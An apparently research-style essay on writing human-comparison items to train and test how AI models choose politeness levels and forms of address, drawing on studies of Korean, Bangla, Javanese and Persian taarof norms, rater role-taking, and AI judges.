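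An appropriate message can still be bad if, for instance, it gives the wrong day. Enochs and Yoshitake-Strain told their raters to judge appropriateness and ignore grammar. A developer could likewise ask separate questions about appropriateness and overall quality. This would take longer, but it would keep raters from treating a typing error as rudeness.

### Ties and missing information

Raters also need separate options for "both acceptable" and "cannot tell", because a forced choice turns either answer into a vote for one draft. A rater would choose "both acceptable" if she understands the relationship and thinks it allows either draft, as it might between two colleagues who are becoming friends, and "cannot tell" if she needs another fact.

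In training, a developer could count "both acceptable" as half a win for each draft, which pulls their scores closer together. The developer should not count "cannot tell" the same way, because either draft might prove badly wrong once the rater has the missing fact. It is better to repair the item by adding that fact.

Suppose 60 of 100 raters choose "cannot tell" when they see only the Saturday request. If only 5 do so after reading about Minsu and Mr Kang, the scenario has supplied most of what they needed. Some raters may choose "cannot tell" to avoid thinking, so the item should require them to name the missing fact. If many write "Are they close?", the developer knows to add how close the two people are.

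### Can a question win?

A model that receives only the request might reply, "Who is the message for?" This could be the best reply, but a rater who has read about Mr Kang may find it pointless because she already knows the answer. If she votes against it, training will discourage the model from asking even when it needs to. Raters should therefore know what information the model had. If it had the full scenario, they are right to vote against the question.

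Asking also takes the user's time. In the earlier Bangla example, the best guess without knowing the addressee was *apni*, with an average penalty of 1.20. On that scale, asking is better than guessing if the delay bothers the user by less than 1.20. A third kind of reply gives two labeled drafts, one for a superior and one for a friend. For a message this short, that would often be better than a question, because the user can pick one immediately.

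### The cost of covering every relationship

Each added factor multiplies the number of items. Suppose a developer wants three ranks (the addressee is above, equal to or below the asker), two distances (close or barely acquainted), two settings (a private text or a group chat) and two genders for the asker:

3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 versions

For 200 requests, that makes 4,800 items. If three raters judge each one, the developer needs 14,400 judgments, or 240 hours of work at a minute each, and has to repeat all of it for every language.

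The Hawaiian tests kept this manageable by spreading their 24 combinations across different situations. That design is enough to grade a student but does not isolate the effect of each factor. The apology to the manager differs from the one to the housemate in power, distance and damage, so nobody can tell which of these made people apologise more.

A pilot can reduce the work while still changing one detail at a time. For each of 20 requests, the developer writes a base version and five variants that each change one detail. Two variants use the other two ranks, and the remaining three change distance, setting and gender respectively. With 15 raters for each of the 120 items, the pilot needs 1,800 judgments.

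The developer then looks for reversals. A sensible rule requires at least 11 of the 15 raters to choose one draft in the base version and at least 11 to choose the other after the change. If all the raters chose at random, this would happen about 0.7% of the time.

Suppose changing the rank reverses the choice for 14 of the 20 requests and changing the distance reverses it for 9, but changing the setting or gender reverses it for none. Varying only rank and distance leaves six versions of each request, so the full set has 1,200 items and needs 3,600 judgments.

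Changing one factor at a time can miss effects that appear only when factors combine. A Korean employee who is close friends with her boss might write casually in a private text but formally in the group chat, so setting would matter only for people who are close. To check for this, the developer could test five requests in all 24 versions with 15 raters each. This adds 1,800 judgments and brings the total to 7,200, half the original number.

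The pilot can also reveal only the differences that appear in its drafts. A Korean woman calls her older brother *oppa* and a man calls his *hyeong*, so the right word depends on the asker's gender. If no request in the pilot mentions an older brother, gender may look irrelevant. The developer should then keep gender for requests that involve such words, even if the other requests leave it out.

Replacing the pilot's human raters with AI models would be risky. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that people's moral judgments shifted strongly with the closeness of a relationship, for example when someone broke a law for a parent instead of a stranger. The judgments of many AI models shifted less or inconsistently. The study used moral dilemmas, not choices of register, but a pilot that used similar models as raters might still discard a factor that matters to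 people.

Researchers have often neglected this kind of preparation. Labben notes that many reused or adapted earlier discourse completion tests to keep their results comparable, and argues that researchers should develop these tests as carefully as language tests. The same advice applies to a scenario about a Korean office translated into Bangla, because the factors that matter may have changed even if the translation is accurate.

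### Can one comparison capture a relationship?

Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, argue that training on human preferences overlooks obligations that develop over time. They focus mainly on companion AI, which people may talk to every day for months. Its memory and emotional responses can make users dependent on it, and they may grieve if the company changes the AI's personality. Raters could approve of every reply without noticing the growing attachment, and the authors write that "no preference pair captures this."

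Pasandi and Pasandi are right about companions, but they are concerned with what develops between a user and an AI model, while the Saturday item is about what one person should send another. They also regard their approach as complementary to judging individual replies.

The objection still has some force for human relationships, because they also have a history. If Minsu has already cancelled twice this month, a brief apology may no longer be enough. An item can include that fact, just as an item about Persian *taarof* can state that this is the neighbour's third offer. The rater only needs to know the parts of the eight years with Mr Kang that affect this message.

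If a comparison item describes only the past relationship, raters cannot tell how the message will affect it later. Suppose an AI model drafts fifty messages from a user to a new colleague, and raters prefer the politer draft every time. Each message may be fine, but together they could keep the user and the colleague from becoming friends. Raters would have to read the whole series to notice.

Developers could also ask the user afterwards how the response worked out. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that a judgment made on the spot can mislead when the consequences come later, and proposes collecting feedback over a longer period. Minsu could report a week later whether Mr Kang seemed annoyed. This would be slow, and he might misread his boss, but it would test the raters' judgment against an actual outcome.

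### Should preferences decide at all?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, that human preferences are the wrong target for AI models. Preferences change over time and between contexts, and they can result from pressure or poor information. They argue that an AI model should instead follow standards suited to its social role, negotiated by the people it affects. For a general assistant, the standard is what a good assistant would do.

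The best answer to the objection comes from their own account of current practice. They point out that raters usually judge how good a response is of its kind, such as how helpful or harmless it is, rather than state what they want for themselves. Developers use these judgments as evidence about a standard. A rater who says that Draft A is the appropriate message from an employee to his department head is making the same kind of judgment. The objection is therefore a strong reason to ask about appropriateness instead of preference, but not to abandon comparisons.

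The item also has to settle which role's norms apply, because Minsu is an employee and the AI model is an assistant. If Minsu asks for a casual message to Mr Kang, office norms may count against it, but a good assistant would probably write it and perhaps warn Minsu, since he may know that Mr Kang hates formality. The raters' judgments should therefore set the default only for users who have not said what they want.

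### Who settles a disputed norm?

Stating the roles does not help if people disagree about what the roles require. Some Korean companies have dropped job titles and told employees to address colleagues of any rank with the same polite suffix, *-nim*. A young employee may welcome this, while an older manager may miss the title he spent twenty years earning. Both can fully understand the relationship in a draft and still rate it differently.

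With a majority vote, the outcome would depend on which raters the developer chose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss alternatives, such as choosing raters from the people a harm would affect most or, in serious disputes, giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. Giving the strongest objector all the weight makes sense for threats or abuse, but for manners it would give the most easily offended person a veto, and AI models would become more deferential with every complaint.

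It is also unclear who is most affected. A casual message might insult the manager, but a rule requiring deference burdens the employee every day. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that some social norms are oppressive, and a norm can be widely accepted partly because lower-ranking people had little say in it. A developer should at least recruit raters from both sides of the relationship and report their votes separately, so that a dispute between managers and employees is not mistaken for random disagreement.

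Sometimes a smaller group has already settled the question. If Minsu's company has adopted *-nim* for everyone, the scenario can include that rule, and raters can apply it whether or not they like it. If there is no such rule, the AI model could offer both forms and explain how each might come across. The asker should then choose, because he knows the addressee and will face the consequences.

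## Can raters judge from a role they do not hold?

A developer who wants to know how Mr Kang would take Minsu's message could ask department heads in Seoul, but few of them do rating work. It is cheaper to ask the available raters to answer as a department head would. This method, called assigned-role rating, can help only if raters know something about the role that they would not otherwise have considered when choosing.

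Psychologists have tested a similar instruction many times and found that it does not make people better at working out what others think or feel. That result applies only in part here, because judging manners is a different and probably easier task.

### Three ways to assign a role

The instruction can ask raters to judge as the asker, as the addressee or as a member of a group. For the two Korean drafts, the formal Draft A and the intimate Draft B, the questions might be:

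| Judge as | Question | What the rater needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| The asker | "You are Minsu. Which draft would you send?" | What Minsu wants from the message |
| The addressee | "You are Mr Kang. Which draft would you rather receive?" | How Mr Kang feels about formality |
| A member of a group | "Which draft would most Korean department heads rather receive?" | How opinion is divided among department heads |

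These questions can have different answers. Minsu may want to sound friendlier than usual, and Mr Kang may find formality tiresome even though most heads expect it. In the earlier scenario, raters are asked which draft is more appropriate for Minsu to send but are not given a role, so they can judge as onlookers.

It also matters whether the rater has ever held the role. A woman of 40 who started as a junior employee and now runs a team can answer for either man from memory. A student has to rely on television dramas and her parents' stories about work. Memories can also go out of date, since a head who was last a junior in 1998 remembers the manners of that time. A man has no experience of being an older sister, although he may have grown up with one.

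### Does imagining someone else's view make people more accurate?

Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, report 25 experiments on this question. They first described some of the tests to 336 people and asked whether participants told to take the other person's perspective would do better or worse than participants without that instruction. About 68% expected the instruction to help, and 16% expected it to hurt.

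In the first 15 experiments, participants judged strangers. They tried to identify emotions from photographs of faces, eyes or postures, tell real smiles from fake ones, or spot lies on video. Those given the instruction said they tried harder to adopt the other person's perspective, and they took longer, but they were slightly less accurate. Their average was about a quarter of a standard deviation lower (d = −0.26). In one of the larger differences, students recognised 17.4 of 24 faces with the instruction and 18.9 without it. The results were uneven, and in one of the three fake-smile experiments participants did better with the instruction.

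People can infer little from a stranger's photograph, so the next nine experiments used pairs who knew something about each other. Some were couples and others had just had a short conversation. They predicted each other's answers about activities, films, jokes, art and opinions. The instruction slightly increased the average error (d = 0.16) and made no reliable difference on two other measures of accuracy. Over all 25 experiments, its effect on accuracy was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.32 to −0.13).

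In one of these experiments, pairs of MBA students held a 20-minute appraisal meeting, with one playing a partner in a firm and the other a manager who hoped for promotion. Each then guessed what the other thought about the manager's chances and abilities. On one of the four guesses, students given the instruction were off by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 21 for the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The other three differences were smaller. The instruction did not help, even though the students knew both ranks and had just talked to each other.

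Asking the other person did help. In the last experiment, one member of each of 104 couples predicted how strongly the other would agree with 20 statements, such as "I have somewhat old-fashioned tastes and habits". Some of them first had five minutes to ask their partner about all or half of the statements.

| What the predictor did first | Average error on a 7-point scale | Exactly right, out of 20 | Thought they had exactly right |
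|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Wrote about a day in the partner's life as if living it | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 1.15 | 7.4 | 14.5 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 1.21 | 6.4 | 13.5 |
| Asked about every statement | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

The people who asked about half the statements improved only on that half. Everyone was badly overconfident, and confidence ratings barely differed between the groups. A developer therefore cannot tell whether raters understand an assigned role by asking how sure they are.

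The control groups in these experiments were also predicting the other person's answers, so the experiments compared two ways of making a prediction and do not show that assigned roles are useless. A rater who usually gives her own preference, and now has to predict Mr Kang's, is making a bigger change than the one the experiments tested.

In the condition closest to an own-view group, participants assumed that the other person saw everything exactly as they did. Their predictions were not significantly worse than the control group's. People often share tastes with their partners, and even with strangers, so their own view can be a decent guess at the other person's, but it is a bad one when the two roles call for different answers.

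Eyal and colleagues included a small test of that kind. A girl puts her violin in a blue box and goes out, and her sister moves it to a red one. Participants who knew this estimated how likely the girl was to look in each box. Those told to adopt her perspective gave a lower estimate for the red box (d = −0.28). Imagining her perspective helped here because the participants' own knowledge caused the error. Similarly, a rater who dislikes formality may need only a reminder that the message is for Mr Kang.

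### Knowing a norm without holding the role

The rule that a junior employee does not write to Mr Kang in the intimate style is public, even though his private opinion of Minsu is hard to guess. Junior employees know the rule best because they have to follow it. Most rules about relationships involve two roles, and people in one role see a good deal of how people in the other behave. A pupil listens to teachers for years, and a younger brother knows how his older sister talks to him.

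But this knowledge has gaps. A junior employee hears how heads speak to juniors but seldom sees what heads write to one another. She will probably notice if someone is scolded for a message, but she won't know about the many messages that annoyed a head who said nothing. So I expect raters to be better at judging what they should send to a superior than how a superior feels on receiving it.

A rater from outside the culture may not know the rule at all. Native Iranians judge *taarof* better than people of Iranian heritage raised elsewhere, who do better than non-Iranians. Asking a Norwegian to answer as a host in Tehran will not teach her when a refusal is sincere. The finding about couples does apply here, because imagining a role adds nothing to what the rater already knows.

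Eyal and colleagues point out that relying less on a stereotype does not necessarily make a judgment more accurate, because some stereotypes are partly true. A rater who believes that older managers like formality could be wrong about Mr Kang and still be right about most department heads. If her belief is roughly correct, it is therefore less likely to mislead her when she is asked about the group than when she is asked about the addressee.

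### Predicting how another group would rate

Researchers who study offensive language have tried *vicarious annotation*, in which raters predict how members of a group they do not belong to would label something. If one group can predict another's labels well, a developer can recruit fewer people from the second group.

Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, analysed an earlier dataset in which American raters judged 2,338 YouTube comments on videos from CNN, Fox and MSNBC, both for themselves and on behalf of people with other political leanings. Republicans agreed with each other more when they predicted other groups' reactions than when they gave their own. Democrats did too when they predicted Independents' reactions.

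High agreement of this sort is poor evidence of accuracy, because raters who share a caricature of Democrats will also agree about what Democrats think. Comparing raters' labels with the other group's own labels is a better test. Independents came closer to Democrats' labels than Republicans did, and closer to Republicans' labels than Democrats did. By analogy, a team leader might stand in for a department head better than an intern would. The analogy is loose, since employees can't avoid their bosses the way political opponents can avoid each other.

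People within each political group also agreed little in their own ratings (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.14 and 0.21), so there was not much of a group view to predict. Department heads probably agree far more about verb endings than Democrats do about rude comments, but a developer should measure how much they agree before blaming stand-ins for failing to match them.

Sharing a person's background helps raters a little. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 social media posts from 123 Americans, who labeled the emotions in their own posts. Three readers of each post matched the writer's age group, gender and race, and three others differed in at least two of these. All six tried to identify the emotions the writer had expressed, which is close to judging as the asker.

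The matching readers reached an F1 score of 0.32 and the others 0.28. F1 combines the share of the author's emotions that readers found with the share of their answers that were right, and 1 is perfect. The difference was statistically significant but small compared with how far both groups fell short of a perfect score. Five AI models of the time scored 0.40, mainly because they found more of the emotions, and adding the author's demographic details to their instructions improved their scores only marginally. Hiring a 55-year-old Korean man to stand in for Mr Kang would probably bring a similarly small gain if he has never managed anyone.

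People who can judge replies on behalf of one persona may also do worse with another. In *EMPA*, Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) evaluate how well AI models support simulated users, each with a written life history and emotional needs. They tried having people review replies on a persona's behalf, but treat this only as a supplementary pilot because of its "limited cross-persona generalizability". A developer who has shown that students can judge replies on behalf of a junior employee should therefore test them again before asking them to do so for a mother-in-law.

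### Starting from the rater's own experience

Another approach is to help raters draw on their own experience. *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, published October 2026) reports an experiment in which 104 people in the United States and Canada rated ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender. Half of the raters had relevant experience, such as having migrated.

Before rating, 60 of the participants read a short scene, such as a town meeting about housing for migrants. An AI interviewer then asked them up to five questions about their own connection to the subject and turned the answers into a first-person account, which they could reread while rating. The other 44 rated the posts without the scene or the interview.

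| Measure | With the interview | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.12 | 2.78 |
| Relevance of the rater's identity or experience, from 1 to 5 | 3.35 | 2.94 |
| Variety of harm labels per post, in bits | 2.05 | 1.88 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.066 | 0.111 |

The variety score would be 0 if everyone chose the same label and about 2.32 if all five were equally common. Raters who had the interview saw more harm on average, but they also disagreed more. To find out why, the researchers read 240 explanations by 24 participants. With the interview, 51% of the explanations drew on the rater's own position, such as a personal experience or group membership, compared with 21% without it. Explanations that relied only on the literal wording fell from 41% to 13%. Raters were about as ready as before to commit to one reading, but they based it on different considerations.

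Munir and colleagues chose posts that people with different backgrounds would read differently, so the effects are probably larger than they would be on ordinary material. The interviewed participants also knew the study was about lived experience, which may have encouraged them to mention it. The AI interviewer could also have shaped the accounts it wrote.

The method asks a rater to recall her own past and does not assign her a role. Before the Saturday item, a developer could ask her about the last time she turned down an invitation from a boss. Such answers would help the developer learn how much Korean workplaces vary. But if she remembers a relaxed boss at a small start-up, she may choose Draft B with him in mind, and the developer won't know that she was not picturing Mr Kang, the addressee named in the item. When an item states the roles, she should be required to explain how her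 own experience differs from the scenario before she votes.

### AI judges with an assigned role

It is easy to give an AI rater any role, but less clear that the role changes its verdicts in the right way.

*SLMJury* (2026) tests small AI models as judges of other models' answers, with instructions to be lenient or strict. The lenient instruction cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by about 10 percentage points because it began to accept wrong answers. The strict instruction cut Phi-4-mini's accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7% when it could reason at length, because it began to reject right answers. Better judges, such as Qwen3-14B, hardly changed. That consistency is useful when an answer is right or wrong regardless of who marks it, but a judge of the Korean drafts fails if it gives Minsu and Mr Kang the same verdict.

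*EMPA* tests whether an AI judge changes its score when the user's priorities change. Zhang and colleagues took 251 cases in which a reply suited the simulated user's needs. They kept the conversation and reply the same but reversed some of the user's priorities, for example by making the user dislike analysis and jargon. The score should have dropped, but an AI judge that gave a score directly lowered it in only 29% of cases and left it essentially unchanged in 52%.

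Their full method lowered the score in 72.5% of cases. It rates a reply separately on understanding, emotional support and encouragement to act, then calculates whether the reply addressed what this user needed most. Some of that sensitivity is built in, because the calculation includes the user's priorities. Still, separating the steps in this way could also help with register. An AI judge could first list what the relationship requires, such as formal endings and no intimate pronouns, and then check each draft against the list.

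Giving an AI judge a persona may change its verdict in the wrong direction. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) examines whether a demographic profile moves the judge's labels closer to that group's actual label distribution or further from it. It cites earlier studies in which personas triggered stereotypes and worsened a model's performance for some identities. Munir and colleagues cite research in which personas explained only a small part of the differences between real raters, and a study in which a rater's earlier judgments predicted her next ones much better than her demographics did.

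These findings favour giving an AI judge evidence about the people it stands for, much as a person might ask their partner. *Beyond a Single Judge* (2026) does this when evaluating AI-made user interfaces, basing each persona's rating on documented evidence instead of a label. For the Korean drafts, the evidence could be twenty earlier choices by real department heads, with their reasons.

### Whose judgment does the developer want?

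Whether a stand-in is adequate also depends on why the designers are consulting raters. Coyne distinguishes three purposes. Under *extension*, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. Under *evidence*, they help the designers find out a fact or learn what a community thinks. Under *authority*, they have a right to decide because they represent the public, rather like a small legislature.

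OpenAI's InstructGPT is one of Coyne's examples of extension. Its developers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they chose raters partly for agreeing with them. In such a project, "answer as a department head would" is shorthand for a rule the designers already have in mind, and the views of real department heads matter only if the designers want the rule to reflect them. The designers can check the raters' answers against their own and overrule any they dislike.

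Coyne argues that evidence about a community's views is usually best suited to judging whether a tone is culturally appropriate. Raters can supply this evidence if they are a representative sample of the community or are good at detecting what it thinks. Raters judging from an assigned role need that skill, which the developer can test. Because a community may be divided, Coyne recommends keeping the share of votes for each answer and not treating disagreement between raters as a sign of poor quality. By that standard, the low agreement after the lived-experience interviews does not in itself show that the ratings were poor.

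Accurate prediction is not enough when a rater has authority over the people he is judging for. A manager might predict perfectly which form of address junior employees would choose for their company, but if the developer counts his vote as theirs, they still have had no say. This is another reason to recruit raters from both sides of a dispute like the one over *-nim*.

One item can involve two of these purposes. Coyne would mostly leave a chatbot's own tone to its designers, because the chatbot is their product. So they can decide how the model introduces the draft to Minsu, but the draft itself should follow Korean manners. If raters voted on the introduction and the draft separately, the developer could treat them differently.

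The instruction should make its purpose clear. Coyne warns that vague instructions leave raters unsure whether to follow company policy, community standards or their own convictions, so their votes mix the three. "Judge as a department head" is vague in this way, because one rater may predict what heads think while another may decide what a good head ought to think. "Which draft would most department heads in Korean companies rather receive?" is clearer because it calls only for a prediction.

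### A test with three arms

A developer can measure how much an assigned role helps by comparing three groups of raters who all see the same scenario and drafts.

| Arm | Raters | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | People who have never been department heads | Which draft would you rather receive? |
| Assigned role | Similar people, allocated at random | Which draft would a department head rather receive? |
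| Role holders | Current department heads | Which draft would you rather receive? |

A separate panel of department heads judges every item beforehand, and its majority choice is the answer key. Each arm's score is the percentage of its votes that match the key. The role holders will not score 100%, because department heads disagree among themselves.

Suppose the scores are 60% for own view, 66% for the assigned role and 80% for role holders. The share of the gap that the instruction closes is

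(66 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 30%

The instruction recovered 6 of the 20 points the developer would gain by hiring department heads, or 30%. If it had lowered the score to 56%, the share recovered would be −20%, and the developer would do better to let raters give their own view.

The estimate needs a lot of data. Even with 1,000 independent votes in each arm, the 95% confidence interval around 30% would run from roughly 10% to 50%, and votes by the same rater are not independent. The share also means little when the whole gap is small. With scores of 78%, 79% and 80%, the instruction would close half of a gap of only two percentage points. The gap could well be small, since the raters whom Munir and colleagues recruited for relevant experience did not give significantly different harm ratings from the other raters.

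Stand-ins can match the key more often than the role holders do. If 80% of heads prefer Draft A and every stand-in knows that most heads do, the stand-ins will match the key every time and the share will be 200%, but their votes won't show that 20% of heads disagreed. The developer should therefore compare the split of votes on each item as well as the score. A reward model trained on the stand-ins' 100–0 split instead of the heads' 80–20 split would be too certain.

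The developer should also look separately at raters who used to hold the role and raters who have only dealt with people in it. If former heads score 78% and students score 61%, the average for the assigned-role arm doesn't show that difference, which is the most useful result because it helps the developer decide whom to hire.

Another group of raters could read real department heads' reasons for their choices on ten other items before judging new ones. The couples who talked improved only on the statements they had discussed, but the researchers had designed those statements to be unrelated to one another. Manners are more systematic, so a rater who learns from one message that heads dislike the intimate style can apply that rule to the next. A few explanations from role holders might therefore bring raters' judgments much closer to the heads' than imagining the role does.

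## Do language models use the relationship once it is stated?

Telling an AI model that Minsu is writing to his department head doesn't help if the model drafts the same message it would have written to anyone. An AI judge can also ignore the relationship when it compares responses. The most direct test is to change only the relationship and see whether the answer changes. Researchers more often state the roles in every item and count the right answers, which measures how well a model does when given the roles but not how much the roles helped.

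Most of the models tested date from 2024 or 2025, and developers have since released stronger ones, so the exact scores are out of date. The kinds of mistakes are still worth checking for.

### Changing or adding the roles

One small Japanese model, TinySwallow-1.5B, clearly responded to changes in the relationship between speakers. In *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, Braun (2026) wrote 56 items about honorifics, each with two scenarios and two possible continuations. The scenarios shared a topic but differed in who was speaking to whom. When the scenario changed, the model favoured a different continuation in 93% of the items. A model that always favoured formal wording would never have switched. On another 56 items, about verbs that depend on whose side the speaker is on, TinySwallow switched in 79%.

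A model that switches could still favour the wrong continuation both times. Braun also tested only one model, on items from a single author. Still, the result shows that even a very small model can use a stated relationship when it only has to compare two given continuations.

Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, compared a model's translations with and without the sender's and recipient's roles in the prompt. They took five English emails from an employee to a supervisor, such as a request for a later deadline and an apology for sending the wrong data. GPT-4.5 translated each email into Japanese with three different prompts. The first only asked for a translation, the second added that a subordinate in the United States was writing to a Japanese supervisor, and the third also explained Japanese business etiquette. Fifty native Japanese speakers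 rated all 15 translations from 1 to 7.

| Prompt | Appropriateness | Willingness to do what the email asks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.52 | 5.41 |
| With roles | 5.72 | 5.55 |
| With roles and etiquette | 5.83 | 5.64 |

Adding the roles raised appropriateness ratings by a significant but small 0.20 points, and the increase in willingness was not significant. The wording changed more visibly than the ratings. With the plain prompt, GPT-4.5 kept the supervisor's first name and added *-san* or *-sama*. With the roles, it switched to surnames, and with the etiquette rules it also used job titles.

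The prompt with roles also asked for a polite, respectful tone, so some of the 0.20 may have come from that request. Every email went from a subordinate to a supervisor, so extra politeness could raise the ratings even if the model did not use the information about who ranked higher. Translating emails from a supervisor to a subordinate as well would have separated the two explanations. Even with the plain prompt, the emails contained clues to the relationship, such as a mention of the report "you asked me to put together".

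Tenzer and colleagues asked participants to judge whether they would be satisfied with each email "as a supervisor", but had recruited them for their native language, not for management experience.

### Too formal in Bangla, too familiar in Javanese

BanglaSocialBench, a benchmark by Sijan and colleagues, has 1,719 items, 590 of which test the choice between *apni*, *tumi* and *tui* when addressing someone. In one, a mother angrily asks her teenage son how his studies are going. The pronoun questions vary the speakers' ages and genders, the setting, the tone and the purpose of the remark, and the model has to infer the right pronoun from these. The other items cover titles and kin terms, family-tree puzzles and social customs.

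The researchers asked twelve models the questions in Bangla: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Qwen 2.5 72B, and DeepSeek V3.1. Overall accuracy on pronouns, titles and kin terms ranged from 46.2% for Llama 3 8B to 81.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Most of the models were too polite far more often than too familiar. DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemma 3 12B often used *apni* even where *tumi* or *tui* was the normal choice. Errors were most common when an elder addressed someone younger and in informal settings. The error rate differed significantly by the speakers' relative age in all twelve models, and by their genders in none.

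A model that ignored the roles and always answered *apni* would make the same sort of mistakes. It would be right when a young nurse speaks to a senior doctor and wrong when the mother speaks to her son. A developer should therefore compare a model's score with the score for always answering *apni*. A formal default can be sensible when the addressee is unspecified, but here the question identifies a mother and her son.

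Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on Gemini 2.0 Flash much more at working out how two people are related than at choosing what one should call the other. It solved 92.5% of the family-tree puzzles, compared with 68.1% for the older model, a gain of 24 points. On address terms, it gained only 5 points.

In Javanese, models erred in the opposite direction. Farhansyah and colleagues wrote 160 scenarios, each giving a context and two speakers' social roles, such as student and teacher. They asked seven models to write one line for each speaker: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Sailor2 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and two SahabatAI models built for Indonesian and Indonesia's regional languages. A separate classifier, 95.7% accurate on test sentences, then checked the speech level of the lines.

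The models used the right level for 41% to 49% of the first speaker's lines and 55% to 60% of the second speaker's. They leaned towards Ngoko, the familiar level. This seems to explain the second speaker's higher score, since the models did better for that speaker only in Ngoko.

Adding guidelines on when to use each level did not help consistently. GPT-4o's accuracy went from 43.1% to 42.5% for the first speaker and stayed at 60.0% for the second. One likely reason is that the models could not distinguish the levels well enough to follow the guidelines. GPT-4o labelled the level of existing sentences correctly 53.5% of the time and did not identify any of the sentences in Ngoko Alus, the familiar level with respectful words.

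Training text is a better explanation than caution for why models overuse *apni* in Bangla and speak too familiarly in Javanese. Sijan and colleagues describe the overuse of *apni* as a conservative strategy, but caution cannot explain the familiar Javanese. Farhansyah and colleagues found that familiar Ngoko dominates many existing Javanese collections, and Sijan and colleagues suggest that Bangla sources are mostly formal. Neither team examined the models' training data, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. If it is right, developers cannot assume that a model will be polite by default in every language.

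### One answer where people accept two

The annotators accepted two pronouns for 157 of the 590 Bangla pronoun questions. An aunt, for instance, might say either *tumi* or *tui* to her niece. Sijan and colleagues counted either as correct. They also measured how strongly six of the models (the two GPT models, the two Llama models, Qwen and DeepSeek) favoured their first choice.

For five of the six models, the median probability of the favoured pronoun was 1.00, whether the question had one acceptable answer or two. Only Llama 3 8B, the weakest model on the benchmark, spread its probability more widely, with a median of 0.54 on the questions with two acceptable answers.

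The models may still have treated the other pronoun as acceptable, because the prompt asked for the letter of the correct option and a model could be confident about which pronoun was more usual. If such a model replaced human raters, it would choose the same pronoun almost every time, whereas people who accept both *tumi* and *tui* would probably split their votes. A reward model trained on its choices would learn to treat one pronoun as required even though Bangla speakers accept either.

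Stating the roles did not settle every question for people either. Sijan and colleagues dropped about 13% of their drafted items because they could not resolve an ambiguity or the cultural basis was too weak. Among the remaining pronoun questions, agreement between two annotators ranged from a kappa of 0.64 for everyday social encounters to 0.79 for hospitals. Developers who write scenarios with stated roles will probably have to discard some too. Discarding them makes a benchmark easier than real use, because users will still send messages in ambiguous situations.

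### Polite replies that break the rules of taarof

If a boss in an office in Iran gets up to pour herself some coffee and offers her employee a cup, he should decline at first. In another case, an employee offers the chief executive a traditional tea from her own culture after a meeting. The chief executive should accept, because declining could seem disrespectful.

Both scenes come from TaarofBench, a set of 450 scenarios that Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues describe in *We Politely Insist* (2025). Each scenario follows a template that gives the place, the user's role, the model's role, some background and the user's opening words. Another field, hidden from the model, describes the reply Iranians would expect. About 70% of the scenarios call for *taarof*, the Persian ritual politeness, and in the rest it would be out of place.

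The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 8B trained further on Persian. They wrote their own replies, and GPT-4 judged whether each met the expectation. In a check of 50 replies, GPT-4 agreed with human judgments 94% of the time. For comparison, eleven native Persian speakers, eleven people of Iranian heritage and eleven non-Iranians each answered 30 of the scenarios.

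| Who replied | Correct where taarof is expected | Correct where it is out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| The five models, in English | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models did about as well as people with no Iranian background, which suggests that they were relying on general good manners. Removing the words "in Iran" also made little difference to the scores of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, so they were probably applying much the same manners wherever the scene took place. Llama 3, however, lost 11.7 points without those words, and Dorna lost 4.5.

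Translating the scenarios into Persian helped much more than naming the country. DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6% to 68.6% in scenarios where taarof was expected. The gains were 33.1 points for GPT-4o, 25.2 for Claude, 12.8 for Llama 3 and 11.0 for Dorna. The roles were the same in both languages, so the larger models must have learned a good deal about taarof that they did not use in English. This is a reason to test a model in the language of the conversation. Someone who asks in English how to answer an Iranian host may get worse advice than someone who asks in Persian.

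Gohari Sadr and colleagues varied the language, the country and the users' gender, but kept the roles in all three comparisons, so their results cannot show how much a model gains from knowing that the person offering coffee is its boss. Measuring that would require testing the same scene without the roles, and ideally also with the roles swapped.

Polite Guard, an automatic politeness classifier, rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met Iranian expectations. Typical failures were accepting an offer at once, thanking someone for a compliment without playing it down, and making a direct request. A rater who looks only for courteous wording would approve of all three, so comparisons judged that way could reward the wrong reply.

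### Training a model on taarof

Gohari Sadr and colleagues then tried to teach taarof to Llama 3 8B. They set aside 105 scenarios for testing and kept close variants of them out of the training set. They tried putting twelve worked examples in the prompt. They also tried training the model on 532 examples, using either supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good replies, or DPO, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse replies.

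| Method | Correct where taarof is expected | Correct where it is out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 37.2% | 63.0% |
| Twelve examples in the prompt | 57.6% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.0% | 77.8% |
| DPO | 79.5% | 70.4% |

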